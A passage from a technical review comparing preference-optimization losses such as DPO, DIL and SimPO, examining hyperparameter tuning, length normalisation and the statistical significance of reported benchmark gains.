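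Dividing by length has much the same effect as choosing a small $\beta$. DPO multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response by $\beta$, and normalised DIL multiplies it by $1/n$. SimPO multiplies the log-probability by $\beta/n$. For a response of 300 tokens, these are the multipliers:

| | Multiplier on the whole response |
|---|---|
| DPO, values searched in the DIL paper | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SimPO, values searched in the DIL paper | 0.0067 to 0.0083 |
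| DIL with length normalisation | 0.0033 |
| DPO, best value for Gorbatovski and colleagues | 0.003 (Llama), 0.005 (Mistral) |
| SimPO, best value for Gorbatovski and colleagues | 0.0033 (Llama), 0.0067 (Mistral) |

Assuming a length of 300 tokens, the best settings for DPO and SimPO nearly coincide after conversion. DIL's built-in strength is in the same range, and only the DPO baseline was kept out of that range. The multiplier determines how large the gap between the log-ratios must be before the training signal from a pair fades. DPO's gradient weight on a pair falls to about an eighth of its maximum when $\beta$ times this gap reaches 2. That requires a gap of 20 at $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of about 600 at $\beta=0.0033$, which a short training run may never reach.

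Normalisation also weakens Xiao and colleagues' explanation for DIL's results, which is that its loss protects the likelihood of chosen responses. In the earlier example with $\rho_w=0.5$ and $\rho_l=0.1$, LSIF pulled the chosen response up 50 times as hard as it pushed the rejected one down. If both responses have 300 tokens, normalised LSIF has an upward pull of 0.998 and a downward push of 0.985, apart from a common factor, which is almost as even as DPO. The difference returns only after much larger changes in likelihood. When the chosen response has lost 30 in log-probability and the rejected one 90, the strengths are 0.90 and 0.55.

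There is also evidence that length normalisation isn't the only factor. SimPO normalises too, but in Xiao and colleagues' training curves for Mistral, the likelihood of its chosen responses still falls further than DIL's. In their table, SimPO scores 10 points below DIL on GSM8K with Mistral and 17 points below with Llama. Dividing by length clearly doesn't guarantee a good arithmetic score, though either SimPO's lack of a reference model or its pairwise loss could account for the difference.

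### An ablation that would separate the causes

Xiao and colleagues compare DIL's three losses, but they don't report DIL without length normalisation or DPO with it. Separating the effect of the imitation objective from that of normalisation would take an ablation, which removes or swaps one ingredient at a time, with five groups of runs. In the third group, DIL would gain a strength setting, $\beta$, making its loss $-\rho_w^{\beta}+\tfrac12\rho_l^{2\beta}$.

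| Loss | Log-probabilities | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | summed | $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 |
| DPO | averaged | $\beta$ from 0.3 to 30 |
| DIL | summed | $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 |
| DIL | averaged | fixed at 1, as published |
| DIL | averaged | $\beta$ from 0.3 to 30 |

If ordinary DPO catches up with published DIL at a $\beta$ of about 0.003, the published lead came from the strength setting. If DPO catches up only with averaged log-probabilities, the lead came from length normalisation. If DIL stays ahead when both losses treat length the same way and get the same search, its loss is better, at least on those tests. DIL's best score may also be higher than the published one, because nobody has tuned its strength setting.

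Fixing the strength parameter $\beta$ instead of tuning it can badly misrepresent how well a loss performs. ASFT, a method related to ORPO, originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta=1$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on TL;DR summaries rose by 43.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, tuning added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. By comparison, DIL's win rate against the chosen summaries was less than three points above DPO's in the published summary comparison.

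### Eight losses trained under one recipe

Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, ran the broadest of these controlled comparisons on chat data, testing eight offline losses in one pipeline. For chat, every run began with SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations and continued with one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and also trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on TL;DR summaries. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates. The experiments took 651 GPU-days, which helps to explain why papers introducing new methods rarely include such comparisons.

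Four of the losses are pairwise, depending only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and four are pointwise. The results are for each loss at its best settings. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and the TL;DR column gives the share of 500 comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's summary over the dataset's reference summary.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | TL;DR, 3B |
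|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 91.4 |
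| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 87.2 |

On summarisation, every aligned model wins between 87 and 93 percent of the time. These scores are too close to the ceiling to rank the methods, but they do show that little difference remains once every loss has been tuned on an easy task. The DIL paper, using Pythia-2.8B, reports win rates of 51 to 60 percent against the chosen summaries. The two comparisons use different base models, judges and instructions, so tuning alone doesn't explain the higher win rates in the first.

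On chat tasks, all eight losses scored within about a point of one another on AlpacaEval with the 3-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on both benchmarks, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The pairwise losses also all beat the pointwise ones with Mistral-7B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse, which fits most of the table. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points at 8 billion parameters, but that lead depends on one good setting. Averaged over each method's three best settings, ORPO scores 25.67 and DPO 26.16. Still, the pairwise losses aren't interchangeable, and the paper's title overstates how similar the methods are. On Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3 percent on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9 percent, although IPO was ahead on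 AlpacaEval.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is harder to dismiss. On Llama-3.1-8B, each pointwise loss was tuned over 24 to 36 settings, compared with 7 for SimPO, 18 for DPO and IPO, and 24 for ORPO, so picking the best setting should have favoured the pointwise losses. Every pairwise loss still had a higher average across its three best settings than every pointwise loss. A different judge, Kimi K2.5, also scored the pairwise models higher on MT-Bench, so the result is less likely to reflect a bias specific to GPT-4.

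### Why the type of loss might matter

Most of the eight losses differ in several ways at once, but ORPO and ASFT both score a response by its log-odds and differ only in that ORPO's loss is pairwise and ASFT's is pointwise. ORPO beats ASFT by 7.4 points on both benchmarks at 8 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the pairwise-pointwise comparison with two other scores in their mathematics experiments. The pairwise version averaged higher across six tests in every case, by 2.4 and 0.9 points for Qwen-14B and by 0.2 and 0.3 points for Qwen-7B.

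Their explanation is that a pointwise loss makes the model use some of its capacity to fit the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which doesn't help it rank the two responses. A pairwise loss stays the same when the same amount is added to both scores, so the model doesn't need to fit that level. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it makes little progress with either loss, so the gap should be largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

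Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this explanation on tiny networks with up to eight hidden units, averaging results over 1,000 runs. When scores in the artificial data were at the same level across prompts, all the losses ranked responses equally well. When half the prompts had raised scores, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but the gap vanished in those with more than four. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is a weaker explanation of the language-model results because the researchers have no independent measure of difficulty. They class a task as intermediate largely because the gap appeared there.

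All three of DIL's losses are pointwise in form. Its BCE variant has the same form as ASFT but uses the log-ratio to the reference model instead of the log-odds, and ASFT was the weakest of the eight on Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that DIL would trail a well-tuned DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard at this size, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test DIL, and LSIF is not among their losses.

They consider this property a drawback, while Xiao and colleagues consider it an advantage. For LSIF, raising both log-ratios slightly by the same amount changes the loss at the rate $-\rho_w+\rho_l^2$. With $\rho_w=1.2$ and $\rho_l=0.8$ this is $-0.56$, so the loss falls when both responses become more likely. This effect could keep chosen responses from losing probability, but it could also interfere with learning to rank them. Both accounts may be right about different tests. Ranking should matter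 most when a judge compares answers, while arithmetic may depend more on keeping good solutions likely.

The mathematics results partly fit this reading. On Qwen-14B, pairwise losses averaged 31.5 to 32.8 percent over six mathematics tests, compared with 30.8 to 31.0 percent for pointwise losses. But on GSM8K alone, the best of the original eight losses was a pointwise one, Cal-DPO, with 87.6 percent, just ahead of DPO's 87.3. On Qwen-7B, the two types overlapped. So the penalty for pointwise losses doesn't extend to GSM8K, where DIL's advantage over DPO looks largest.

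Cal-DPO is also a useful precedent because it comes from DIL's lead author. Gorbatovski and colleagues list it among the methods whose claims to be best depended on details of the set-up. After tuning, it trailed DPO by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval. It is a mixed case, however, because its loss combines DPO's pairwise term with two pointwise ones.

### Twenty variants of DPO

In March 2026, Li published a preprint comparing 20 DPO variants, counting DPO itself, with five seeds each. The models were Qwen-2.5 models that had already learned to follow instructions. For the preference methods, the pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's practice problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and only SimPO was significantly worse:

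| Variant | GSM8K, % | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | +4.12 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | +3.85 |
| IPO | 52.36 | +2.59 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | +2.40 |
| CPO | 51.43 | +1.67 |
| KTO | 50.48 | +0.71 |
| DPO | 49.76 | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | −11.54 |

Li concludes that changing the loss adds about one percentage point and that researchers should put their effort elsewhere. The table doesn't establish this, because failing to show that a four-point gain is real doesn't show that it is absent. The top two variants both support the likelihood of the chosen response: ORPO includes an SFT term, and DPOP, in its original form, penalises any fall in that likelihood. This agrees with what the SLiC and CPO results suggested about arithmetic, so part of the gain may well be real. Pointwise losses had no obvious disadvantage here, which is consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues finding no gap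 with their smallest model.

The seeds raise a more serious problem. Li found that his program had not passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so runs meant to differ were identical. According to his appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss under all five seeds. Identical training followed by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, should give identical scores, yet his table lists a spread of at least 0.6 points for every variant. That spread is hard to reconcile with the identical losses, and the significance tests depend on it. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. Their order didn't change, which supports the main comparison but leaves most of the 20 variants unconfirmed.

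Li did not tune the variants individually either. Every method in his table of settings uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the four preference methods listed there use $\beta=0.1$. This is not the published default for SimPO, although Li writes that the variants ran with their published defaults. Xiao and colleagues, following the SimPO paper's search, used $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5. On mathematics, the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found was 20 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO on Qwen-7B. Li's $\beta$ was therefore probably close to ideal for DPO but about 200 times too small for SimPO.

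SimPO's other setting made this worse. Its loss requires $\beta$ times the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses to exceed a margin $\gamma$, which Li set to 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap has to reach 5 per token, so the chosen response's tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average as the rejected one's. At the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ that the SimPO paper recommends, the required gap is 0.5. Because the model can never reach a gap of 5, the loss keeps changing its weights at close to full strength, which is enough to explain a poor score at 1.5 billion parameters. SimPO's significantly lower score than DPO's is therefore better evidence about that setting than about the method.

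### Rankings that change with model size

Li's other main result is that the order of the methods changes with the size of the model. These are GSM8K scores under strict matching, except in the last column:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
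| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Under strict matching, SFT ranks first of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and last at 7 billion, while SimPO moves from last to first. Under flexible matching, SimPO ranks fourth at 7 billion, because its lead came mostly from better formatting. SFT still falls to last under both rules, so the ranking still depends partly on model size.

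The cause of SFT's fall is less clear. SFT learned from the dataset's own solutions rather than the model's attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter model that already scores 75.82 percent may have little to learn from those solutions. In the main comparison, Li also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, only for the 7-billion-parameter model. He argues that LoRA isn't responsible because it made little difference in a separate test at 3 billion parameters. But the model in that test had trouble with the answer format and scored below 20 percent under strict matching however it was trained. Its scores can't show how LoRA affects a model that formats its answers properly, and Li had no full training run at 7 billion parameters for comparison.

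The spread between methods also depended on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K scores ranged from 38.7 for SimPO to 58.0 for SGRPO, a spread of 19.3 points. On MATH the spread was 0.54 points, or 27 problems out of 5,000. Since the training problems came from GSM8K, Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

The DIL paper's results don't fit that rule. Although Xiao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset, their Llama scores on GSM8K ranged from 22.7 percent for IPO to 49.0 percent for DIL. This is possibly because their models started from plain SFT, while Li's had been through their developer's full post-training and may have been harder to damage. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could also have widened the range.

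DIL's win rates come from Pythia-2.8B and may not generalise to larger models. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw almost no difference between loss functions at 3 billion parameters but a clear one at 8 billion, so a lead on Pythia is poor evidence for a lead on Mistral or Llama, even if the judge is reliable.

### Where the studies disagree about SimPO

SimPO is the method on which the three studies seem furthest apart:

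| Study and test | SimPO's $\beta$ | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 2.0 or 2.5 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 2.0 or 2.5 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 21.5 | 19.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 20 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
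| Gorbatovski and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen-14B | 20 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Li, GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 0.1 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Li, GSM8K with flexible matching, Qwen-7B | 0.1 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the rows are grouped by test. SimPO is slightly ahead of DPO when a judge compares chat answers, but behind it in five of the six GSM8K rows. In the sixth, the gap is less than half a point. The GSM8K deficit varies with the settings and is largest where SimPO was tuned worst. But SimPO was still four points behind after a full search on Qwen-7B, so poor tuning isn't the only cause.

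The exception is the DIL paper's win rates, where SimPO trails DPO by about three points against the chosen summaries and two against the chosen replies. If Xiao and colleagues used the same search for Pythia, they tried no $\beta$ below 2.0. In the later study, which used a different base model, the best value for summaries was 0.5, and SimPO and DPO were level at that setting. An untuned SimPO baseline is a likely explanation for the gap, and it would have made DIL's lead over SimPO look larger than it should.

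Other work suggests that the choice of loss function can matter and that showing this takes a lot of compute. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) compared eight existing methods on simulated robots, where the true reward is known and no judge is needed. Most performed poorly when the preference labels were noisy or the data mixed good and bad behaviour. An automatic search then found a new loss for each setting that clearly beat all eight. Each step of that search trained 256 agents and measured their true reward, so the new losses were tuned to the task far more than the existing methods were. The result shows that a loss fitted to a particular flaw in the data can perform best on that data, and a ranking from one dataset may not carry over to another.

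For language models, Li cites *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a 2025 benchmark by Spangher and colleagues that covers 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. An even split would give each algorithm about 200 runs, compared with five per variant in Li's own study and probably no more than four for each version of DIL. Li objects that the benchmark uses a single model size, so it can't show whether the ranking changes between small and large models.

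## Working out whether a difference exceeds chance

Even when the training recipes match, one method can beat another by chance. A different set of 1,319 problems, no harder than GSM8K's, would have given every model a slightly different score. Training also involves chance, because the random seed sets the order of the data. Xiao and colleagues report no error bars and don't say how many times they trained each model, but their scores and the sizes of the tests are enough to estimate how much scores vary with the choice of questions. The standard errors for DIL below are calculated here from those published figures.

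### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

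For DIL's Llama score on GSM8K, $p$ is 0.4898 and $n$ is 1,319, so the standard error is 1.4 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 46.3 to 51.7 percent.

The formula can understate the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals of this kind do so on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. DIL's six tests are all larger than that, but MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and HumanEval only 164 problems. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. If some of MuSR's questions share a story, its standard error is larger than the one given below.

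### DIL's leads over its closest rivals

For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

If two models were equally good, a gap of more than 1.96 of these standard errors would turn up about 5 percent of the time. By convention, researchers call a larger gap statistically significant. Here is how far DIL leads the best of the other methods on Llama-3-8B:

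| Test | Closest rival | Lead, points | Lead, questions | SE of DIL's score | SE of the difference | Lead divided by SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | SimPO | 0.61 | 73 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| BBH | SimPO | 0.40 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| MuSR | CPO | 1.16 | 9 | 1.80 | 2.54 | 0.5 |
| MATH | DPO | 0.15 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | SLiC | 0.16 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.95 | 0.1 |
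| ARC | SimPO | 0.18 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 0.1 |

None of the six leads has a z-score close to 1.96. On three tests, DIL leads by about two questions. Replacing DIL's default LSIF loss with its UKL variant changes the GSM8K score by 1.97 points, which is 12 times DIL's lead over SLiC.

The results on Mistral-7B are similar, with one exception:

| Test | Best other method | DIL's lead, points | SE of the difference | Lead divided by SE |
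|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | SFT | −0.14 | 0.58 | −0.2 |
| BBH | DPO | +0.32 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| MuSR | DPO | +0.40 | 2.55 | 0.2 |
| MATH | SimPO | +0.46 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K | KTO | −4.39 | 1.85 | −2.4 |
| ARC | SimPO | +0.68 | 1.99 | 0.3 |

Of the twelve gaps, only KTO's lead over DIL on GSM8K exceeds 1.96 standard errors. DIL's narrow loss to SFT on MMLU-Pro is well within the range chance could produce, as are SLiC's and CPO's leads over DIL on GSM8K, at 0.8 and 0.5 standard errors.

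The choice of questions can't plausibly explain DIL's lead over DPO on GSM8K. On Llama, DIL scores 48.98 percent and DPO 38.67, a gap of 136 questions and about 5.4 standard errors. On Mistral, the gap is 10.43 points, or 6.1 standard errors. A difference in formatting or cut-off answers could still explain either gap.

### Pairing the answers

The calculation so far treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and models trained from the same starting point tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by ignoring every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If model A alone is right on $b$ questions and model B alone on $c$, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$, and Miller's paired formula becomes

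$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If DIL solved 101 GSM8K problems that SLiC missed, and SLiC solved 99 that DIL missed, DIL's lead would still be two problems, but the standard error would fall from 1.95 points to 1.07.

Xiao and colleagues don't give the question-by-question results that this formula needs, but their published scores are enough to show that the Llama leads on MATH, GSM8K and ARC aren't significant at the 5 percent level. If the two models are equally good, each question on which they disagree is like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way with a probability of 6 percent, and six with a probability of 3 percent. A lead must therefore be at least six questions to be significant, even if the models agree on every other question, and these three leads are smaller than that.

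For the other three, significance depends on how often the two models disagreed. DIL's lead on BBH would be significant only if DIL and SimPO disagreed on fewer than about 140 of the 5,761 questions. On MuSR, DIL and CPO would have to disagree on about 20 or fewer of the 756 questions. Agreement that close seems unlikely after separate training runs. On MMLU-Pro the limit is about 1,400 of 12,032 questions, or 12 percent, which is possible for two models that started from the same SFT model. The MMLU-Pro lead is the only one of the six that might turn out to be significant with the full answers.

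When those answers are missing, a rule of thumb from Wang (2025) can help. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. By this rule, the MMLU-Pro lead rises to 1.4 standard errors, the other five stay below 0.7, and KTO's lead over DIL on Mistral rises to 3.4. Wang expects even smaller errors for closely related models, so the rule may somewhat understate the evidence for DIL's leads.

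Even with pairing, very small tests can detect only large differences. On HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it, for models that answer each problem once and solve half of them. GSIL's lead over SPIN on HumanEval was 4.9 points, below both thresholds. Sampling many answers to each problem and averaging the results would lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

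It also helps to check how small a difference the test can detect. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance, which is roughly 4 points on GSM8K under Wang's rule. Detecting a true difference of 0.16 points that reliably would take about 770,000 questions.

### The win rates

The same formulas apply to win rates, with prompts in place of questions. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the SFT model's in 75.47 percent of comparisons and preferred CPO's to the SFT model's in 73.13 percent. Xiao and colleagues don't state the number of comparisons. The table assumes 500 only for illustration, since exactly 500 comparisons would make every win rate a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which these are not.

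| Dataset and opponent | DIL | CPO | Lead | SE of the difference | Lead divided by SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, SFT summaries | 75.47 | 73.13 | 2.34 | 2.76 | 0.8 |
| TL;DR, chosen summaries | 60.25 | 58.89 | 1.36 | 3.10 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic-HH, SFT replies | 73.32 | 72.30 | 1.02 | 2.81 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic-HH, chosen replies | 65.02 | 63.39 | 1.63 | 3.03 | 0.5 |

CPO is the closest competitor in every row, and none of DIL's leads over it is statistically significant. Without pairing the results by prompt, it would take about 2,700 prompts for the largest lead to reach 1.96 standard errors. With pairing, 500 prompts would be enough only if GPT-4's verdicts on the two models differed on 35 prompts or fewer.

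DIL's leads over DPO are larger, at 2.7 to 5.7 points, but with 500 comparisons they would be only 0.9 to 1.9 standard errors. DIL's win rate of 60.25 percent against the chosen summaries, however, would be 4.7 standard errors above an even split. So at this sample size, we could be confident that GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the chosen ones, but not that DIL beat the chosen summaries more often than CPO did.

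### Variation between seeds

A standard error calculated across test questions measures only the uncertainty in one trained model's score. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware differences and the uncertainty of judge models to these sources of error.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much the random seed affects results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed. With 1,000 test questions, the usual error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. The researchers write that they had been "reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

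For preference training, reported variation between seeds differs widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found little variation over three seeds, whereas *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found more for SimPO. After fixing the fault in his program, Li measured several methods with three seeds each, and Oh and colleagues did the same for online DPO.

| Study | Training | Score | Standard deviation between seeds, points |
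|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO and a variant | accuracy on two benchmarks | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Li | IPO, Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.3 |
| Li | DPO, Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.7 |
| Li | KTO and SimPO, Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 2.2 each |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | SimPO, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.4 |
| Oh and colleagues | online DPO with the Skywork judge, three small models | win rate against SFT | 2.8 to 3.2 |

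(Li's figures here are recalculated from his individual runs. His own are about a fifth lower because he divides by the number of runs instead of one less, which matters when there are only three.)

A single run can be further off than these numbers suggest. Li's original SimPO model scored 43.44 percent on GSM8K, but his three runs with working seeds averaged 38.67, and the best reached 41.09. An average over many questions can also hide variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2 percent overall, and two KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3. On the 200 questions that involved four events, the KTO runs scored 35.0 and 41.5. DPO may be steadier than most methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made models' political answers less sensitive to the seed.

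If each method has one run, both runs contribute seed variation to the difference, so a standard deviation of 0.7 points per run becomes 1.0 for the gap. That alone is larger than five of DIL's six leads on Llama. The GSM8K gap between DIL and DPO is large enough to hold up. If both methods varied by 2.2 points, the highest figure for GSM8K in the table, the combined standard error would be 3.7 points and the gap would still be 2.8 times that. The measurements of seed variation come from other models and data, and an occasional collapse like those in the online DPO experiments would invalidate the calculation. But a similar gap appeared on both base models, so a single unlucky DPO run is an unlikely explanation.

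A paper needs error bars for both the variation between seeds and the choice of test questions. As Wang points out, running more seeds doesn't remove the second source of error, because every run uses the same questions. In *Learning Where It Matters*, a new method called GAPO averaged 38.19 percent on AlpacaEval 2 over three seeds, and SimPO averaged 33.83 percent. Scores varied between seeds by far less than that gap, but each score also has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of questions, because the test has only 805 prompts.

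A comparison with only a few seeds can also miss a real difference. Li writes that five seeds per method give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the chance is about 20 percent by the usual t-test calculation. An 80 percent chance requires a difference of about two standard deviations, which is more than 4 points for a method as variable as KTO was in his tests.

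### The best of several settings

Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the reported score. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 4 runs will average about 1.0 point above the method's true level, the best of 12 about 1.6, and the best of 64 about 2.3.

If Xiao and colleagues picked the settings by test score, SLiC could have gained about 1.3 points more than DIL from selection alone, because it had up to 64 runs and DIL had four. The difference would be smaller if they picked one setting for all six tests, since a lucky run on one test may not be lucky on the others. Comparing DIL with the best of eight baselines on each test also puts it at a disadvantage, because the highest of eight scores is likely to be a lucky one. DIL's narrow leads may therefore understate its advantage,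 but the published numbers aren't enough to tell by how much.

*Learning Where It Matters* handles part of this problem well by separately reporting the result from the seed used to develop the method and leaving it out of the average.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The main table in the DIL paper compares DIL with eight other methods on six tests and two base models, which makes 96 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, about five of the 96 would pass the 5 percent significance threshold by chance.

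The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 96 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/96, or about 0.0005, so a difference has to exceed 3.47 standard errors instead of 1.96. Li used the same correction for his DPO variants, with 19 comparisons.

In an unpaired test, ten of the 96 differences exceed chance, all in DIL's favour. Eight are on GSM8K, where DIL beats DPO, f-DPO and SimPO on both base models, and IPO and KTO on Llama. The other two are against SLiC on ARC and MuSR, with Mistral as the base model. SLiC's MuSR score is suspicious because it is 33.74, the same as its GSM8K score. So most of the differences that are clearly larger than chance are in arithmetic, against methods that got worse at it during training.

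The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. Someone who asked in advance only whether DIL beats DPO on GSM8K would need no correction. Someone who looked only at the gap to the best other method on each test would have 12 comparisons and a threshold of 2.87 standard errors. KTO's lead over DIL on Mistral, 2.4 standard errors, would miss that threshold but pass under Wang's rule. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons are related, as they are here, so a difference that fails it may still be real.

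### Six small leads in the same direction

DIL comes first on all six tests with Llama, which seems to be some evidence of a real advantage even if no single lead is. If all nine methods were equally good and the tests were independent, a given method would come first on all six about once in 530,000 tries.

But the tests aren't independent, because all six scores come from one trained Llama model. If its seed produced a generally better model, it would score higher on every test. In the extreme case, where all six tests measure the same thing, the probability of coming first on all of them by chance is the same as for one test, which is one in nine. If they amounted to two independent tests, the probability would be one in 81.

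A better approach is to average the six tests and compare DIL with one rival at a time. The closest rival is then CPO, which averages 38.8 percent to DIL's 40.5. This 1.7-point lead is much larger than most of the leads in the first table because CPO isn't close to DIL on every test. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 points, so the lead is 2.5 standard errors. That is good evidence that this particular DIL model is better on these tests than this particular CPO model, though it falls just short of the 2.73 threshold for comparisons with eight rivals. Pairing would probably reduce the standard error enough for the lead to pass that threshold.

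DIL's average lead over CPO is weaker evidence about the method. When Oh and colleagues used strong judges and random pairs, the average change on seven standard tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.6 points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that lead falls to about 1.6 standard errors.

The Mistral results come from a second training run, though with a different base model. DIL comes first on four of the six tests with Mistral, still far more often than expected by chance if the tests were independent. But KTO has the higher average, 35.7 percent to DIL's 35.6, because its lead on GSM8K outweighs its small deficits on the other five tests.
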